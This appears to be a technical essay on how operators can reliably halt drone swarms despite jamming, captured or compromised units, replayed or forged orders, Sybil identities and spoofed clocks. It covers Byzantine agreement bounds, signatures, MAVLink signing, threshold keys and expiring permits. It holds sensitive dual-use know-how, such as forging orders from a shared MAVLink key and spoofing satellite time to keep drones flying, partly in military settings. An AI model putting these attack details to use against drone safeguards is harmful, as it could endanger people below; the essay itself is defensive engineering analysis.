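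The remaining option is a second medium that the jammer doesn't cover. Satellites can reach drones behind hills, but their signals are weak after travelling so far and therefore easy to jam, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a US research institute. A beam of light is much harder to jam because it is narrow, but it needs a clear line of sight, and optical links between drones are still at an early stage. The essay suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which one expensive drone controls many simple ones that carry only slow optical receivers. Slow receivers are enough for a halt order, which needs very little data. Underwater robots can receive the order as sound, which travels far better than radio in seawater. In the air, the noise of a drone's own propellers would make a siren hard to detect.

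### What jamming has changed in war

Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that both sides of the war now routinely use electronic warfare against drones. Satellite links have also been unreliable. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that disruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones.

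One response to jamming has been to control drones through a trailing optical fibre instead of by radio. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Radio jammers don't affect the fibre, so a pilot can still call off an attack as long as it is intact. But each fibre connects only one drone to one ground station, so stopping 100 drones takes 100 working fibres. A drone whose fibre breaks can't receive the order from a neighbour unless it also carries a radio.

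The other response is to build drones that need no link. The Hoover Institution's essay notes that many Ukrainian drones already operate largely on their own, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that the country's military considers AI and autonomous systems crucial. A drone that used to crash or turn back when a jammer cut its link may now continue to its target, and its operator can no longer stop it.

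Autonomy also gives designers less reason to maintain a link. A radio adds weight and cost, and its transmissions can reveal the drone's position, so the designer of a drone that can finish its mission alone may remove the radio or keep it switched off. A receiver that never transmits would avoid most of the risk of detection and still let the operator send a halt order. But a drone with only a receiver could not relay that order to others, so every drone would have to hear the operator directly or stop by itself after a period of silence.

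## Compromised units: suppressed, replayed and forged orders

A jammer attacks the swarm's links from outside. An enemy who captures a drone or breaks into its software controls one of the relays, and the other drones expect that relay to pass orders on. The compromised unit can ignore the halt order itself, and it can also interfere with the order in six main ways:

| What the compromised relay does | Effect | Main defence |
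|---|---|---|
| Drops the order | Drones that depend on it keep flying | Other paths |
| Delays the order | The order arrives late, perhaps after a newer one | Other paths and order numbers |
| Alters the order | "Halt" becomes "resume", or the landing site changes | The operator's signature |
| Replays an old order | Yesterday's halt stops today's mission | Mission and order numbers, or timestamps |
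| Invents an order | The swarm stops or restarts for an enemy | The operator's signature |
| Poses as many units | One liar outvotes the honest units | Identities issued before launch, or measurements of where each signal comes from |

The operator's signature is the most valuable of these defences, because a swarm without one needs many more units and paths.

### Orders without signatures

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave Byzantine units their name. In this problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

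Three drones therefore can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a lead drone sends an order to Drones A and B, which then tell each other what they received. Consider two cases:

1. The lead drone is honest and orders both to halt. B is compromised and tells A that its order was "carry on". A must halt, because the lead drone is honest.
2. The lead drone is compromised. It orders A to halt and B to carry on, and B truthfully tells A that its order was "carry on".

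A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must halt in both. By the same reasoning, B must carry on whenever the lead drone tells it to, whatever A reports. So in case 2, A halts and B carries on, although both are honest.

Adding a fourth drone solves the problem. The lead drone sends its order to A, B and C, each repeats it to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three values it has. If C is the traitor, A and B each have two true values and one false one. If the lead drone is the traitor, A, B and C end up with the same three values because they all repeat honestly, so they make the same choice. When there is no majority, they follow a default, which in a swarm should usually be to halt.

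The general bound follows from the case of three drones. If some method let 3*f* units cope with *f* traitors, three drones could each simulate *f* of those units. One compromised drone would then account for only *f* simulated traitors, so the three drones could cope with it, which is impossible. Relaxing the timing doesn't help, because Lamport and colleagues prove the same bound for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

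By this bound, a swarm of 100 can tolerate up to 33 traitors, but the original method is impractical at that size. Tolerating just eight would take more than 600 quadrillion messages, though later methods need far fewer.

The 3*f* + 1 bound matters most when the source of the order may be lying. An operator is usually honest, so drones in direct range can obey. A drone out of range has to judge an order that came through relays, so it depends on how many separate paths lead to it. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement also requires the number of faulty units to be less than half the network's connectivity, the smallest number of units whose removal would split it. Coping with *f* compromised units therefore takes 2*f* + 1 paths with no relay in common.

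If compromised relays control *f* of the independent paths to a drone, the drone needs at least 2*f* + 1 paths to receive genuine shutdown orders and reject forged ones. Suppose it obeys an order once *q* copies have arrived over different paths. The relays can forge *f* copies, so *q* must be at least *f* + 1. They can also drop the *f* genuine copies sent through them, so the other paths must still supply *q* copies. This requires at least *q* + *f* paths in total, or 2*f* + 1 with the smallest safe *q*. If false halts did no harm, the drone could obey a single copy and *f* + 1 paths would be enough, but any captured drone could then stop the entire swarm.

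In the ten-by-ten grid from earlier sections, each drone has four neighbours, so at most four independent paths lead to it. If orders are unsigned, the grid can guarantee delivery only when no more than one relay is compromised.

Counting paths is harder when drones move, because a relay may be on one route now and on another a minute later. Maurer, Tixeuil and Défago (2014), in *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, give an example in which an enemy must remove two units to cut the sender off from the receiver, although no two independent paths join them. They prove that reliable communication in a moving network depends on the number of units an enemy must remove, which must be greater than 2*f*, where *f* is the maximum number of compromised units. In their protocol, each message carries a list of the units it has passed through. The receiver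 accepts a message once no group of *f* units could have handled every copy.

### Waiting for several neighbours

A compromised drone can't easily tell one neighbour "halt" and another "carry on" by radio, because all the neighbours in range hear the same transmission. Certified propagation takes advantage of this. Units that hear the operator directly accept the order and announce it. Every other unit accepts the order once *t* + 1 of its neighbours have announced it, where *t* is the largest number of compromised neighbours that any unit has. At least one of those *t* + 1 neighbours is honest, so the order is genuine.

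The tolerable value of *t* depends on how many neighbours each unit has. Suppose the units form a large square grid, and each hears every unit up to *r* rows and *r* columns away. That gives it (2*r* + 1)² − 1 neighbours. Now suppose the order has reached every honest unit on one side of a long straight line. A unit just across the line has *r*(2*r* + 1) neighbours on the informed side. Up to *t* of them may be compromised, so it can count on only *r*(2*r* + 1) − *t* honest announcements, and it needs *t* + 1. Therefore

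*t* < *r*(2*r* + 1)/2.

With *r* = 2, each unit has 24 neighbours, and up to 4 of them may be compromised. As the range grows, the tolerable share approaches a quarter. No method that uses unsigned messages can exceed this limit. The simple rule falls somewhat short of it because a unit near a corner of the informed area has fewer informed neighbours. A version in which units also repeat what they heard their neighbours announce reaches it.

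This caution can stop a genuine order in a sparse swarm. Suppose the operator's radio takes the place of one drone in the four-neighbour grid, and the drones require two announcements in case one neighbour is compromised. The operator's four neighbours accept the order directly. The four drones diagonally next to the operator each hear two of those neighbours, so they accept it too. Every other drone borders at most one drone that has accepted, so the order stops after reaching eight drones, even if no drone in the swarm is compromised.

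The bound assumes that no messages are lost, and losses make matters worse. If each of a drone's four neighbours announces the order once and half of all messages are lost, the drone has a 1 in 16 chance of receiving no copy but a 5 in 16 chance of receiving fewer than two.

### One honest path is enough

With a signed order, a drone no longer needs to count copies. Relays can't forge the operator's signature, so a single valid copy is proof enough. Suppose Drone 17 is out of the operator's range and up to three relays connect them:

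```
              +--- A ---+
              |         |
Operator -----+--- B ---+----- Drone 17
              |         |
              +--- C ---+
```

The operator sends "halt", and the compromised relays claim that the order was "carry on".

| Relays in place | Compromised | If the order is unsigned | If the order is signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Drone 17 can't rule out that A invented the order | Drone 17 halts |
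| A and B | B | One says "halt" and the other "carry on", so Drone 17 can't tell which is true | Drone 17 halts on A's copy |
| A, B and C | C | Two against one, so Drone 17 halts | Drone 17 halts |
| A, B and C | B and C | The liars outvote A, and Drone 17 flies on | Drone 17 halts on A's copy |

If orders are signed, *f* + 1 independent paths guarantee delivery wherever the *f* compromised units are, because at least one path avoids them all. A single path is enough if every relay on it is honest. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed orders work with any number of traitors as long as the loyal units remain connected to one another, but they assume that messages between loyal units always arrive. Fair-lossy links can drop messages, so relays must keep repeating the order.

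The four-neighbour grid can therefore guarantee delivery against any three compromised drones instead of one, and it usually does much better. If 8 of the 100 drones are compromised at random, the chance that they surround even one honest drone on all four sides is only about 1 in 600. An enemy who can choose which drones to capture is more dangerous, because eight captured drones can form a ring around five others. Those five would need a courier or a direct transmission from the operator.

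Maurer and colleagues object that signatures take a lot of computation, that each unit needs the public key of every possible sender, and that distributing those keys usually requires a trusted authority. These objections are weak for a halt order, because there is typically one sender, whose public key the operator can load into every drone before launch, and each drone has to check only one valid signature. A compromised unit could still send thousands of false signatures to keep its neighbours busy, so a drone should limit how many it checks from each neighbour. Maurer and colleagues' more serious objection is that signatures are secure only if nobody has stolen the secret keys.

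### Replayed orders

A signature shows who issued an order but not when. An enemy can record a genuine halt order on Monday and retransmit it on Tuesday with its valid signature, without capturing a drone. The order must also include something that shows whether it is current.

The order numbers that keep a late order from overriding a newer one also stop replays, as long as the drone's memory survives a restart. Timestamps depend on the drone's clock instead. If the drone sets that clock by satellite navigation, an enemy who fakes the signal may be able to make a genuine order look out of date.

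Halt and resume orders need different expiry rules. A resume order should expire within seconds, so that a compromised relay can't hold it back and release it after people have walked into the area. A halt order shouldn't expire during its mission, because a drone that receives it an hour late should still stop. If the halt order includes a mission number, drones can accept it throughout that mission and reject it if it is replayed during a later one.

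Someone who steals the key can sign a resume order with the highest possible number, and the drones will then treat every later halt as old. The drones could refuse any order whose number jumps too far ahead, but then a drone that was out of contact for a long time might refuse a genuine one. It is simpler to have no resume order, or to sign it with a different key and let any halt override it regardless of their numbers.

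### Delayed keys and MAVLink

Some systems avoid digital signatures because they are long and slow to compute. TESLA, a protocol for authenticating broadcasts, uses short codes and reveals each key only after it has been used:

1. Before launch, the operator creates a chain of keys by repeatedly applying a one-way function to a random number. The drones store the last result. The operator then uses the keys in reverse order, so anyone who learns a key can calculate the earlier ones but not the later ones.
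2. In each time slot, the operator attaches to each message a code calculated with that slot's key, which is still secret.
3. A few slots later, the operator broadcasts the key. The drones check that it belongs to the chain and then use it to check the code.

Under TESLA, a captured drone learns each key too late to misuse it, because the others reject any message that arrives after its key may have become public. But this rule also rejects genuine orders that arrive late. If a courier takes 100 seconds to cross a partition, the drones on the far side will reject its copy unless the operator waits more than 100 seconds before releasing the key. That delay would make every other drone wait as long before obeying. TESLA also needs reasonably accurate clocks. It suits a steady stream of messages within range of the sender better than a halt order that passes through relays.

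Many small drones, including those running PX4, communicate with their ground stations through the MAVLink protocol. Its second version offers optional message signing, which adds 13 bytes to each message: one for the link number, six for a timestamp and six for the signature. The timestamp counts in steps of ten microseconds from the start of 2015. A receiver rejects any message older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, which is a good defence against replays.

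MAVLink's message signing is a weak defence against a captured drone. The sender signs a message by hashing it with a 32-byte secret key, and the receiver needs the same key to check the signature, so any drone that can check an order can also forge one. If all 100 drones share a key, an enemy who extracts it from one of them can halt or redirect the other 99. The operator could share a different key with each drone, but then relays couldn't check orders meant for others, and one broadcast would have to carry 100 separate codes. A better solution is to put an ordinary digital signature inside the MAVLink message, which has room for it.

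A halt order can also use a simpler scheme, because it needs to convey only that the mission is over. Before launch, the operator chooses a random 128-bit number and stores its hash in every drone. The hash is easy to calculate from the number but practically impossible to reverse. To stop the mission, the operator broadcasts the number, and each drone hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A captured drone contains only the hash, so it can't issue the order. Replays are harmless as long as each mission uses a new number. The message is a fifth as long as the 640-bit signed order in the section on jamming, so the same heavily spread transmission would take 13 milliseconds instead of 64. The scheme's main disadvantage is that the message can't carry details such as a landing site.

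### Who should be able to halt the swarm

All these schemes fail if an enemy steals the operator's key. The thief can then issue valid orders that the drones cannot distinguish from the operator's. A false halt may do as much damage as a jammer or a missile. It can end a search for survivors or bring down a swarm over enemy territory, and a false hard stop over a city would drop 100 drones on the people below. But if the operator locks the key away so carefully that nobody can reach it in an emergency, the drones keep flying when they should stop.

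A threshold signature reduces both risks. Several people each hold a share of the key, and any *k* of them can together produce a signature. The drones check it with a single public key, so the order doesn't get longer as more people sign. Suppose each holder is reachable in an emergency with probability 90%, and an enemy manages to steal any given share with probability 1%:

| Holders needed to sign | Chance that the holders can issue a halt | Chance that an enemy can forge one |
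|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

On both counts, requiring two of three key holders to sign is better than relying on one. These figures assume the holders are independent, which is optimistic if all three work in the same building or keep their shares on similar laptops. The drones also keep flying while the operator looks for a second holder to sign.

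Different orders can require different numbers of holders. A false soft stop over an open field does little more than interrupt the mission, so any one of the three holders should be able to order it. A hard stop or a restart could injure somebody, so it should require two. The 128-bit number also works well here, because an operator can give copies to a site manager and the local police, who could use it only to stop the mission. For a military swarm over enemy territory, where a false halt might let the enemy capture all 100 drones, even a soft stop should probably require two holders.

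If someone steals a key, the operator must tell the drones to stop trusting it. This message is as hard to deliver as the halt order itself, and until it arrives, the drones will still obey the thief. Sometimes the drones can detect the theft themselves. In the signed version of the generals' problem, a treacherous commander may send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to another. Lamport and colleagues point out that once the lieutenants exchange these orders, they know the commander is a traitor, because only the commander could have signed both. Likewise, if a drone receives two different orders with the same number and valid signatures, either someone has stolen the key or the operator has made a serious mistake. Halting is usually the safest response in either case. A thief could trigger this halt deliberately, but could also use the key to order one directly.

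### One unit posing as many

Counting neighbours or votes is pointless if one radio can pretend to be 50 drones. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. Under the monotonic shutdown rule described earlier, each drone stops once it has seen 51 votes, so one captured drone using 51 names could stop the whole swarm.

If a swarm's membership is fixed, its owner can issue each unit a signed identity before launch. A captured drone can then use only its own identity and any others whose keys the enemy has stolen. This doesn't work if strangers' robots can join the swarm, but a robot in such a swarm may be able to detect false identities from the physical properties of the radio signal.

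In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), five honest ground robots tried to agree on a heading while three hostile robots kept broadcasting a different heading. Each hostile robot used two false identities as well as its own, making nine hostile identities in total. Each honest robot swept an antenna in a circle to estimate the directions from which each sender's signals arrived. Two identities with the same pattern of directions probably belong to one radio.

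A single measurement of this kind is often wrong. Each robot therefore converts its measurements into trust values between 0 and 1 and keeps a statistical lower bound on their average for each link. It trusts a link only when the bound rises above one half. The bound that Kaminsky and colleagues use limits the chance that the robot ever trusts a hostile link, however many measurements it takes. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every new measurement, would give the robot many chances to make that mistake.

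In 35 trials, no honest robot trusted a hostile link. The honest robots needed an average of about 40 measurements per link to classify every link correctly, and about 21 before trusted links connected them all. An earlier method connected them after about two measurements, but it let through an average of 70 hostile messages per trial, and the robots agreed on a wrong heading every time. In simulations with 500 honest and 500 hostile robots, correct classification took about 91 measurements.

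These results are impressive, since most methods fail when hostile identities outnumber honest ones. But the robots distrust every link by default, so a robot would need dozens of measurements before it obeyed an unsigned halt order from a new neighbour. Kaminsky and colleagues also assume that the set of hostile links never changes, so a drone captured mid-mission would keep the trust it had already earned.

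In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025), each robot avoids the initial wait by relying mainly on its own starting value at first and giving its neighbours more weight as it becomes surer of them. If this weight grows slowly, the robots agree on a more accurate value but take longer. This works for a quantity such as speed, which a robot can adjust gradually, but a drone either obeys a halt order or doesn't. If the order is signed, the drone can check the signature and decide after one message, whichever unit delivers it.

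### Excluding bad units

Signatures protect the halt order, but a compromised unit can still send false information about everything else, such as its position or whether it has stopped. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a swarm to identify and ignore such units.

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) uses accusations to block hostile robots. When a robot catches another misbehaving, for example reporting a target where the first robot can see there is none, it floods a signed accusation through the swarm. The others can't tell whether the accusation is true, but honest robots never accuse one another in this scheme, so at least one of the two must be hostile. Each robot therefore pairs accusers with the robots they accused, making as many pairs as possible with no robot in more than one, and blocks both members of every pair.

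If the honest robots have made enough accusations, every hostile robot ends up in a pair with an honest one, and the swarm ignores both. Wardega and colleagues simulated 200 honest and 100 hostile robots following a moving target, and the honest robots had blocked all the hostile ones after roughly 200 to 400 time steps. By then, half of the honest robots must have been blocked too. They could still follow the target and forward messages from others, but the other robots didn't use their observations. In a smaller example with seven robots, one of the two blocked honest robots was the only robot that could see the target.

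The scheme needs the network to stay connected after losing any *F* hostile robots, which takes a connectivity of *F* + 1. A standard method that discards extreme values needs a connectivity of 2*F* + 1, and its designer must also choose *F* in advance. When Wardega and colleagues set *F* to 100 in the same simulation, information about the target couldn't spread, and when they set it to 15, the hostile robots kept misleading part of the swarm.

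A swarm should be careful about using accusations to enforce a halt. Wardega and colleagues' scheme depends on honest robots never accusing one another, and they leave mistaken accusations to future work. When links are poor, a drone that keeps flying may simply have missed the order. Its neighbours should resend the order several times before accusing it of disobedience, and even then they can't be certain that it is disobeying.

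Another approach is to have the robots vote, giving more weight to those with a good record. In *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 12 small robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark. Each staked reputation tokens on its report, and the swarm decided once robots had staked two thirds of the tokens available for that decision. The majority then received the tokens of those that had voted against it. A higher threshold could let attackers with less than a third of the tokens block decisions by staking nothing, while a lower one could let them hold a majority of the stakes and force a false decision.

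Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with real robots. In most of them, between one and four robots attacked by lying, staying silent, doing both or physically getting in the way. The swarm rejected all the attackers' false reports. Pacheco and colleagues say that 12 robots can tolerate 4 faulty ones, but this leaves no margin, and the 3*f* + 1 bound for unsigned messages would allow only 3. In five of 400 longer simulations, all with four attackers, the attackers gained control of more than 60% of the tokens. The first decision in these simulations took six minutes on average. After about five decisions, the average fell to 3.7 minutes as the attackers lost tokens. That may be fast enough to decide which robot needs repair, but it is far too slow for a halt.

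The robots record reports and tokens on a blockchain, a shared record that each of them stores and checks. *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* (Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi, 2022) reports that an earlier blockchain scheme for swarms needed messages 40 times as large as a conventional method and reached agreement more slowly. Larger messages are harder to get past a jammer. Pacheco and colleagues consider the overhead of their own design manageable, but they did not test it under jamming.

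### When the swarm removes honest robots

A swarm that robots can join during a mission must also decide whom to admit and whom to expel. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, studied a swarm that makes these decisions by vote. The robots estimate what share of a floor is white, and each regularly submits a list of robots it suspects. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can submit lists only after a probation period, and Zakir and colleagues compared periods of 1 and 10 valid estimates.

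Zakir and colleagues simulated three situations, each starting with 12 robots. In the hardest, the swarm was healthy at first, but hostile robots kept arriving, two more after every removal. With the longer probation, the hostile share of the swarm rose to as much as 80% but later fell below a third. With the shorter one, it reached 100%, because hostile robots gained the vote almost at once and expelled the honest ones. The loss of honest robots could also halt the blockchain, which prevented further removals. They ran each version of this experiment once with eight real robots, and the size of the swarm changed in a broadly similar way.

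The swarm wrongly removed honest robots in all three situations, although less often with the longer probation. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot could see an unusual part of the floor and report an estimate that looked false. The robots also treated near-identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest estimates become similar as a swarm approaches agreement. Some hostile robots exploited this uncertainty by reporting estimates only slightly below the average.

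Wrongful removal affects an honest robot much as a false halt does, and it involves the same trade-off. A stricter rule expels more hostile robots but also more honest ones. The stalled swarm could not have stopped if stopping had required a vote, which is another reason to let a signed halt order take effect without one.

Exclusion can interfere with a halt if designers apply it too broadly. A drone should still obey a signed halt order that arrives from a neighbour on its blocklist, because the signature proves that the order is genuine whoever relayed it. It should also keep sending the order to blocked neighbours, because some of them are uncompromised drones that the swarm has blocked by mistake and would otherwise be the last to receive it.

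Units can use a blocklist to ignore a compromised unit, but the list can't shut off that unit's motors. If 8 of 100 drones are compromised and the other 92 correctly identify all of them, the eight can still fly anywhere. Wardega and colleagues mention an earlier proposal in which patrolling robots surround a misbehaving robot and obstruct it. This might work with slow ground robots, but a drone can climb over its pursuers, and the pursuers have to keep moving after the operator has ordered them to stop. Stopping a compromised drone without chasing it requires hardware inside the drone that the enemy's software can't override.

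## Stopping without a message: permits that expire

A drone behind a hill or inside a jammed area may never receive an order to stop. The operator can instead regularly send permission to continue, with each drone set to stop by itself if it goes too long without fresh permission. To halt the swarm, the operator stops sending permission. A jammer that blocks every message also halts the swarm, instead of keeping it in the air.

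### Dead-man switches and leases

Railways have long used this idea. The driver holds down a pedal or handle, and the train brakes if the driver lets go. Many electronic devices have a similar safeguard, a watchdog timer that restarts the device unless its program keeps resetting the timer. An expiring permit applies the same idea over a radio link.

The version that suits a swarm comes from file servers. A workstation that keeps its own copy of a file relies on the server not to change the original, but the server can't wait forever for approval from a workstation that may have crashed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a guarantee with a time limit. For perhaps ten seconds, the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

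For files that many workstations share, Gray and Cheriton had the server broadcast a single renewal to everyone at regular intervals. To change a file, the server left it out of the next renewal and waited for the existing leases to expire. It didn't need to contact every workstation, collect replies or know which workstations held a lease. A swarm operator can do the same with squads. If the renewal lists squads 1 to 10 except squad 4, squad 4 stops when its current permit expires and the others keep flying.

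### The algorithm

Before launch, the operator gives every drone a public key, a mission number and the permit length *T*, and sets its clock. Then:

1. Several times in every period *T*, the operator broadcasts a signed renewal containing the mission number and the time of issue.
2. A drone that receives a renewal checks the signature and the mission number. If the time of issue is later than that of its stored permit, it stores the new one and relays it. Otherwise, it drops the message.
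3. When a drone's clock reaches the stored time of issue plus *T*, the drone enters its stopped state and keeps its radio on.

The operator should still send an ordinary halt order, because it will stop most of the swarm sooner. A drone that has received a halt order must ignore all renewals for that mission, since renewals sent earlier may still be travelling between relays.

The swarm's designers also have to decide what triggers each renewal. If a computer sends renewals automatically, the swarm will keep flying even if its operator faints. If the operator has to hold down a switch to keep renewing the permit, it should expire when the operator faints, but this can fail. In the Waterfall train crash near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the dead-man's pedal down.

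### When the last drone stops

Suppose the operator issues the last permit at time *t*₀. At that moment, an honest drone's clock is slow by at most ε, and afterwards it loses at most a fraction ρ of each second. At any later time *t*, it therefore shows at least

*t*₀ − ε + (1 − ρ)(*t* − *t*₀).

No permit has a later time of issue than *t*₀, so the drone must stop by the time its clock shows *t*₀ + *T*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the longest it can keep going:

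*t* − *t*₀ = (*T* + ε)/(1 − ρ) ≈ *T*/(1 − ρ) + ε.

A cheap quartz clock errs by perhaps 50 parts in a million, or 0.18 seconds in an hour. With a ten-second permit and an ε of 0.2 seconds, every honest drone begins stopping within 10.2 seconds of the last renewal. Even a clock that runs 1% slow raises this only to 10.3 seconds. A soft landing from 50 metres at two metres per second then takes another 25 seconds.

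The formula doesn't include the loss rate, the number of relays or the jammer's power. The guarantee also holds during a network partition, which defeats every scheme for delivering a halt order. But it covers only honest units, because a compromised drone can ignore an expired permit as easily as an order.

Gray and Cheriton note that a lease fails if the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, whereas the opposite errors only cause extra traffic. In a swarm, a slow clock on a drone keeps it flying too long, and a fast clock at the ground station may lead the operator to send people onto the field too early. An operator who takes over from a crashed ground station must also wait, because the drones may still hold permits that the old station issued.

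### Why the time must run from issue

Relaying would destroy the guarantee if each drone simply started a ten-second timer whenever a permit arrived. Suppose Drone 1 receives the last permit, holds it for nine seconds and passes it to Drone 2, which starts its own ten seconds. If each drone does the same, the hundredth receives the permit almost 15 minutes after the first. Two drones that repeatedly accept the same permit from each other could keep flying until their batteries ran out. An enemy could also keep drones flying by recording the permit and replaying it.

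If the time runs from issue, a delayed copy is simply worth less. A permit that arrives after nine seconds allows one more second of flight. Gray and Cheriton subtract the same delay in their formula for the time a workstation can actually use,

*t*_c = max(0, *t*_s − (*m*_prop + 2*m*_proc) − ε),

where *t*_s is the term that the server grants, *m*_prop is the message's travel time and *m*_proc is the time each machine takes to process it. They allow for clock error by ending the lease ε early, and a drone can do this too. If the travel time and the allowance together exceed the term, the lease is useless on arrival, so a permit has to last longer than its slowest normal route through the relays.

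Peers may relay permits but must never create them. If any drone could issue a renewal, two drones behind a hill could authorize each other forever, and a single captured drone could keep the other 99 in the air after the operator stopped sending renewals. The drones therefore need a key that can verify permits but can't sign them.

The one-way chain of keys from the TESLA protocol makes an even lighter permit. The operator reveals one key at a time on a fixed schedule. A drone hashes each new key repeatedly until it reaches one it already knows, then uses the number of hashes to work out when the new key was due for release. A drone that misses a few keys can still verify a later one. A 128-bit key is only 16 bytes, so the drones can include the latest one in the position reports they already broadcast. Stopping squads separately would require one chain per squad.

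### False time

The guarantee depends on ε, which an enemy may be able to increase by faking the satellite signals that many drones use to tell the time. Setting a drone's clock back by an hour keeps its permit valid for an extra hour, and setting it back repeatedly can prevent the permit from ever expiring. Setting the clock forward past the permit's expiry time stops the drone immediately.

A drone can avoid this by taking the time from the operator just before launch and relying on its own quartz clock afterwards. The clock drifts by less than a fifth of a second in an hour-long mission, so the drone has little need for satellite time. If it does accept corrections, it should refuse any that exceed the drift its clock could have accumulated. Signed renewals can also correct a slow clock, which matters because a slow clock makes the permit expire late. A renewal can't arrive before the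 operator issued it, so if the drone's clock shows a time earlier than the one in the renewal, the clock must be slow and the drone can safely move it forward.

Permits can also work without a shared clock. Gray and Cheriton point out that leases need only clocks with a known maximum drift, because the server can state the term as a duration. A drone could start a timer as it sends the operator a request containing a random number, and the operator would sign a reply containing the same number. The operator can't have issued the reply before the drone sent the request, so the drone can count *T* from the request without running past the permit's end. This removes ε from the formula, but every drone now needs a working link in both directions, and a jammer beside the operator's receiver can stop the whole swarm.

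### How often drones stop by mistake

A drone may also stop receiving renewals because the link has failed, even though nobody wanted it to halt. Suppose half of all renewals fail to arrive, and each permit covers ten renewals, so a drone stops only if it misses ten in a row. If losses are independent, a drone misses all ten in a given window with probability (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of 100 drones does so is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^100, or about 9%.

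The risk of a false stop is higher over a whole mission than in a single window, because a run of ten losses can begin at any renewal. On average, a run of *k* losses first appears after 2^(*k*+1) − 2 renewals, which is 2,046 for *k* = 10. With one renewal per second, each drone flies for an average of 34 minutes before a false stop. In a swarm of 100 drones, the first will probably stop within half a minute, and about 83 will have stopped within an hour.

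Sending renewals more often solves this problem quickly. For a ten-second permit at 50% loss:

| Renewals per permit | Chance that a given drone misses them all in one window | Chance that at least one of 100 does | Chance that at least one of 100 stops by mistake within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9% | Practically certain |
| 15 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 29% |
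| 30 | 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.05% |

At 90% loss, keeping the hourly risk for the whole swarm down to 1% takes about 170 renewals per permit, or 17 a second. This is feasible with short messages, but keeping them short sacrifices some protection against jamming. If the operator stretched each renewal over 64 milliseconds, like the heavily spread halt order, sending 17 a second would take more than a second of transmission every second, not counting relays by the drones.

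Sending more renewals doesn't help a drone that loses contact completely for twelve seconds, because it will miss all of them. The permit has to outlast the ordinary gaps in coverage. A one-minute permit would outlast most of them, but a drone flying at ten metres per second could then travel 600 metres after its last renewal, compared with 100 metres on a ten-second permit.

False stops worried the developers of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. One proposal was to trigger a failsafe whenever a copter lost contact with its ground station for more than five seconds. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, objected that a copter might then return or land unexpectedly just because its user had connected a telemetry link and later unplugged it. An operator can reduce this risk by making the first response mild. For example, a drone whose permit has expired might hover for 20 seconds,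 resume if a renewal arrives, and land if none does. If the operator needs the drones on the ground, the time bound must include those 20 seconds.

### A jammer can now stop the swarm

A jammer can keep a swarm flying by blocking a halt order, but it must block the order for as long as the flight is to continue. If the swarm relies on ten-second permits, a jammer can bring it down by blocking renewals for only about ten seconds. A 10-watt transmitter uses 100 joules in that time, about a thousandth of what it would use in three hours.

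For many civilian operators, this is a good tradeoff. If someone jams a drone that is inspecting a bridge or delivering a parcel, the drone lands early and the operator loses time and perhaps the drone, while a swarm that nobody can stop might injure people. Jammers can already disrupt such flights. The same reasoning applies to software agents, which can usually pause safely. An interruption is more serious for drones searching for survivors in a collapsed building, where the concrete may block the renewals just when the drones are doing the most good.

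A military operator's adversary wants the swarm to stop and may jam it every day. Short permits would let that adversary stop the swarm by jamming it, then capture the drones that landed. Enloe's argument that a swarm must keep working when communications degrade is therefore more persuasive against short permits than long ones. A single permit that covers a 40-minute mission needs no renewal message that a jammer could block, and it still prevents the drones from attacking the next day. However, an operator who changes their mind in the second minute has to get an ordinary halt order through.

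An armed swarm would probably be better served by a separate permit for each action. Permission to attack could expire after a minute of silence, while permission to fly lasted long enough for the drone to get home. Jamming would then protect the target without helping the enemy capture the drone. But a force that expects jamming around every worthwhile target could not accept losing those attacks, and will probably choose drones that continue without a link.

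### What a drone does when it hears nothing

The value of an expired permit depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour. The usual options differ greatly in how soon they effectively halt the drone.

| Behaviour | What happens | When it counts as a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The drone carries on with its mission | Never |
| Return | It flies back to its launch point | Once it has landed, which takes over three minutes from 3 km away at 15 metres per second |
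| Loiter | It hovers or circles | Only while its battery or fuel lasts, so another behaviour must follow |
| Land | It descends where it is | Once it is on the ground, if the ground is suitable |
| Terminate | It cuts thrust and falls, or opens a parachute | Almost at once, as a hard stop |

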